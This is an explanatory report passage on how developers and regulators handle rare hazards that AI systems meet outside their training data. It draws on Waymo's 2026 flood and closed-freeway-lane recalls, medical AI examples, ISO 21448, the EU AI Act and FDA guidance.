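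The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). But the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring after approval than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Monitoring can reveal errors that a simulator's developers missed, but the public is exposed to the hazard in the meantime.

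### Is the simulated hazard as common as the real one?

A simulator can pass a test of appearance or behaviour and still produce a hazard at the wrong rate.

| Check | Appearance | Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding known extremes | Can reveal missing or distorted features | Tests how a known kind of hazard develops | Not tested if researchers supply the start of each event |
| Rebuilding recorded crashes | Tests only what the records show | Can reproduce the original movements, but can't confirm what would have happened with another driver | Not tested |
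| Pairing real and simulated drives | Tests sensor output only if the team compares it | Can reveal errors in situations the team has driven | Can improve estimates for events in the real drives |
| Physical spot checks | Can test sensors on staged objects | Tests the car, but not how real people react | Not tested |
| Monitoring after approval | Can supply new recordings for comparison | Can reveal unexpected behaviour | Can test the rate once there are enough events |

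The CrashSim study also compared the mix of crash types in simulation with the mix in real crashes, but this tests only how common each type is relative to the others. If head-on collisions make up a tenth of both real and simulated crashes, the simulator could still produce ten times too many crashes per mile.

Real-world driving can test a simulator's absolute rate for moderately rare hazards. If a simulator predicts that a hazard occurs once every 10 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles should contain about 27 cases. Finding only five would mean that the simulated rate was too high for those roads or that the cars failed to record most cases.

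If the simulated rate is one case per billion miles, the expected number of cases in about 270 million miles of real driving is only 0.27. Finding none would fit that rate, but a hazard ten times as common would also produce no cases over that distance about 7% of the time.

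## What can be done when the data cannot be had?

Nobody can record or simulate every hazard, so developers also use safeguards that don't depend on examples of the hazard. They can keep the system away from conditions it might handle badly, detect inputs that look unfamiliar, check its plans with separate software, hand the decision to a person, or have the system stop. Waymo combines several of these, but its driverless cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026 and again that autumn.

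### Narrowing the operating domain

A company can restrict the places and conditions in which its system operates without learning anything new about the hazard. Waymo did this in 2026 to keep its cars out of floodwater.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

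A limit like this works only if somebody can predict where the hazard will be. Forecasters can usually predict heavy rain, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. Road agencies plan many construction closures in advance, but police can stop traffic on a freeway at any moment. Limits also have a drawback, because a passenger who can't get a driverless ride in a storm may decide to drive.

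The equivalent in medicine is a device's *indications for use*. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The restriction protects patients outside this group only if clinics follow it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm if they differ too much. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it classifies what the image shows. One common method measures how far the features of a new image are from the training average:

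distance² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here *z* is the new image's features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. An image that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2. If it is two above on one and two below on the other, the distance is about 9. In principle, the method can therefore detect an unusual combination of conditions even when none of them is unusual by itself.

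A model's confidence is a weaker signal. A classifier that has only the categories car, truck and pedestrian must divide 100% of its confidence among them, even when the image shows an elephant. Disagreement among several forecasts can also fail as a warning. The model trained without strong cyclones made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, and all of them showed a storm that was much too weak.

False alarms limit how cautious a detector can be. Suppose it flags 90% of clips that show a person lying in the road and 1% of ordinary clips. If 1 clip in 100,000 shows the hazard, there will be about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one. With ten-second clips, a car that stopped for every alarm would stop for no reason about once every 17 minutes. Some dangerous scenes also look ordinary, such as an empty lane behind a row of cones.

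Medical tests of these detectors have had mixed results. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2023) compared detectors on the records of tens of thousands of intensive care patients. The detectors could pick out records that were very different from the training data, but detecting those that were only somewhat different remained an unsolved problem. Those records are often the ones that matter, because an unusual patient still looks a lot like other patients.

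*Abstaining* means that a system gives no answer when it can't give a reliable one. IDx-DR does this when the quality of an eye photograph is too poor. In its main trial (Abràmoff et al., 2018), it gave a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 patients whose photographs experts could fully grade. Its image-quality check catches blurred photographs, but a sharp photograph of a rare eye disease could still pass.

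A detector can also miss a difference that doesn't appear in the input. The heart models that Schubert and colleagues evaluated failed partly because of which patients doctors had chosen to test, and an ECG doesn't record that choice.

### Checking plans with separate software

Waymo described another safeguard in August 2026. An independent layer of software in the car checks every path that the main driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It can overrule a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

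The software can do the physical part of such a check without recognising what is in the way. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road. If something solid is 25 metres ahead and the proposed path keeps the car at full speed for another second, the car will be only 11 metres away when it starts to react. The checker can reject that path whether the object is a fallen ladder, a deer or something nobody has filmed.

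But the sensors still have to detect the object, and the physical limits have to be right for the road surface. A closed lane is harder, because it may be empty for several hundred metres. Driving into it is illegal, but the checker can apply that law only if it recognises the closure.

The checker also helps less if it tends to fail in the same situations as the main system. Suppose the main system would enter 1 closed lane in 1,000, and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. If the failures are independent, a car enters 1 closed lane in 100,000. If half of the main system's mistakes involve closures that neither system can recognise, the rate is about 1 in 2,000. Waymo's layer is also based on AI, so it may share the main system's weaknesses even though it is separate software.

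### Handing over to a person, or stopping

A person can often make sense of a scene that is new to a model. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

This safeguard works only if the car requests help, and a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane has nothing to trigger a request. The answer also takes time, and at 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. Remote assistants make mistakes too. In January, one wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

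Assistants can fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a query every 20 minutes, and 50 assistants can each answer two a minute. The assistants receive 50 queries a minute and can answer 100. If a power cut disables traffic lights across the city and each car now sends a query every two minutes, they receive 500 a minute and can still answer only 100. Something similar happened during a power outage in San Francisco, when Waymo's cars froze in large numbers (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

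Stopping is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. A car that stops in a fast freeway lane can cause a crash, and one that stops on a narrow street can block an ambulance. According to Maxwell, Austin's leaders said Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Engineers can plan for the car to pull over where there is room, but in a construction zone the hard shoulder may be closed.

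Handing over to a human usually works better in medicine than on a freeway because there is more time. In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to refer the case to a doctor. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with no increase in missed cancers, and it cut the doctors' workload by 66%. But CoDoC uses the diagnostic model's confidence score, so it could still miss a rare cancer that the model labels healthy with high confidence.

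Stopping can be dangerous for patients too. An artificial pancreas can suspend insulin when a patient's blood sugar gets too low, which may prevent a blackout. But if it left insulin off for many hours, the patient could develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars could encounter freeway construction zones throughout the year, and they drove into a number of them. The table combines Waymo's account of the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with reports on the autumn incidents from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

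| When | What happened | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | Six incidents in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | The cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
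| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes | Unusual circumstances, with a fix still in development |

After the May incidents, Waymo paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made better use of information about planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one anyway. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July, according to Sataua.

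The autumn incidents included three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, a Waymo tried to get around police cars holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department it has corrected the problem.

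On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix ready, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, the second time in six months that it had narrowed the operating domain. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished installing a fix for this problem on 6 November.

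None of these accounts lists missing training data as the cause of the failures. Waymo left the space for the cause blank in both the flood report and the spring construction report. Too few training examples could make a car fail to recognise a construction zone, but so could a bad map, a sensor problem or a poorly chosen threshold. Waymo did have some recordings of construction zones, since its researchers had included them in their 2025 collection of unusual scenes.

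Some of these failures may have had causes other than a shortage of examples. The car in the flood had detected the water but continued. If a car recognises a closure but gives more weight to avoiding something else, engineers may need to change its priorities rather than collect more footage. The collision at the intersection may have happened because the software stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as meeting situations they "have no script to handle", but that is a newspaper's summary and doesn't establish the cause.

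The software fix in June was evidently not enough, but we can't tell from the counts whether it helped. There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the cars may have driven very different numbers of freeway miles in the two periods. Several of the incidents happened at the same place on the same day. One badly marked closure can mislead every Waymo that passes until somebody notices, because the cars run much the same software.

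### Is a ban reasonable for such a safe car?

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn freeway incidents, and its cars crash much less often than human drivers overall. If the ban moves passengers into cars with human drivers, total injuries could rise.

That argument is weaker on freeways than in cities, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Eleven incidents without an injury also don't prove that driving into a closed lane is harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, the chance of an injury in each could be as high as 24%, since that rate would still produce no injuries in eleven incidents about 5% of the time (0.76 to the eleventh power). Road workers are most at risk, and they gain nothing from the ride. A temporary ban on freeways, the one type of road where the fault keeps recurring, seems reasonable. Waymo could keep operating on city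 streets, where the evidence for its safety is much stronger.

Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for their use to expand, a judgement about public acceptance as much as risk.

### Learning from incidents

Each time one of its cars enters a closed lane, Waymo records a situation its system failed to handle. Because the company collects this data on public roads after deploying the system, road workers, passengers and other drivers bear part of the risk.

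Some gaps in the data are unavoidable, since no test can include a hazard that nobody has thought of. But a company can reduce the risk by expanding slowly. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it opens a new service. During the autumn pause, it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If one of these cars heads for a row of cones, the specialist can take over and Waymo still gets the recording.

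Governments can also make companies bear more of the cost, or share more of what they learn. California adopted rules in 2026 that let police cite the operators of driverless cars. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but the bill did not advance. Without such a rule, regulators and rival companies may learn of a dangerous pattern only after a crash, a complaint or a popular video.

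### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers are supposed to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. They must also keep watching for new hazards once the cars are in use.

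A team can estimate an upper limit on how often unknown hazards occur, even though it can't list them. If test cars drive 3 million freeway miles without meeting any new kind of hazardous scenario, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per million miles. This assumes that someone would recognise a new hazard in the recordings and that future driving will resemble the test.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk AI to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. These requirements were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated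 products such as medical devices.

Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws. Under the Act, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For the systems the Act covers directly, Article 15 also requires robustness, which providers can achieve partly through backup or fail-safe plans, so the Act doesn't rely on good data alone.

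The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that developers use data that represent the patients the device is meant for, and report performance separately for important groups of patients. Such guidance isn't legally binding, but companies that ignore it may have trouble getting a device approved.

### When representative data leave out the hazard

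A duty to use representative data doesn't necessarily get enough examples of a rare hazard into the dataset. Suppose a hospital has a million scans, and ten show a condition that affects 1 patient in 100,000. The data are representative of the hospital's patients, but ten examples are probably too few for training and testing. Adding 990 cases from a registry would bring the total to 1,000, but it would also make the condition look about 100 times more common than it is.

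Adding the 990 cases hardly matters by the Kullback–Leibler measure that Stefani and colleagues use for aviation data. If we consider only whether patients have the condition, the divergence after the addition is about 0.0009, far below the cut-off of 0.05 for an "excellent" match. The conflict becomes serious when a team balances the data so that half the patients have the condition. This raises the divergence to about 0.69 and makes the model's probabilities far too high unless somebody corrects them.

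A team can avoid much of the conflict by using separate datasets for separate purposes. One test set can keep patients in their natural proportions, to estimate how many alarms will be false in the clinic. Another can contain as many cases of the rare condition as the team can find, to measure how many the model misses. Article 10 allows providers to meet its requirements with a combination of datasets. Older FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in scans also lets developers add difficult cases to a study, which the FDA calls stress testing.

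Neither Article 10 of the EU AI Act nor the FDA's draft guidance sets a minimum number of examples for a rare hazard. The developer has to decide how many are enough, and a regulator who wants to challenge that decision has to know that the data should cover the hazard.
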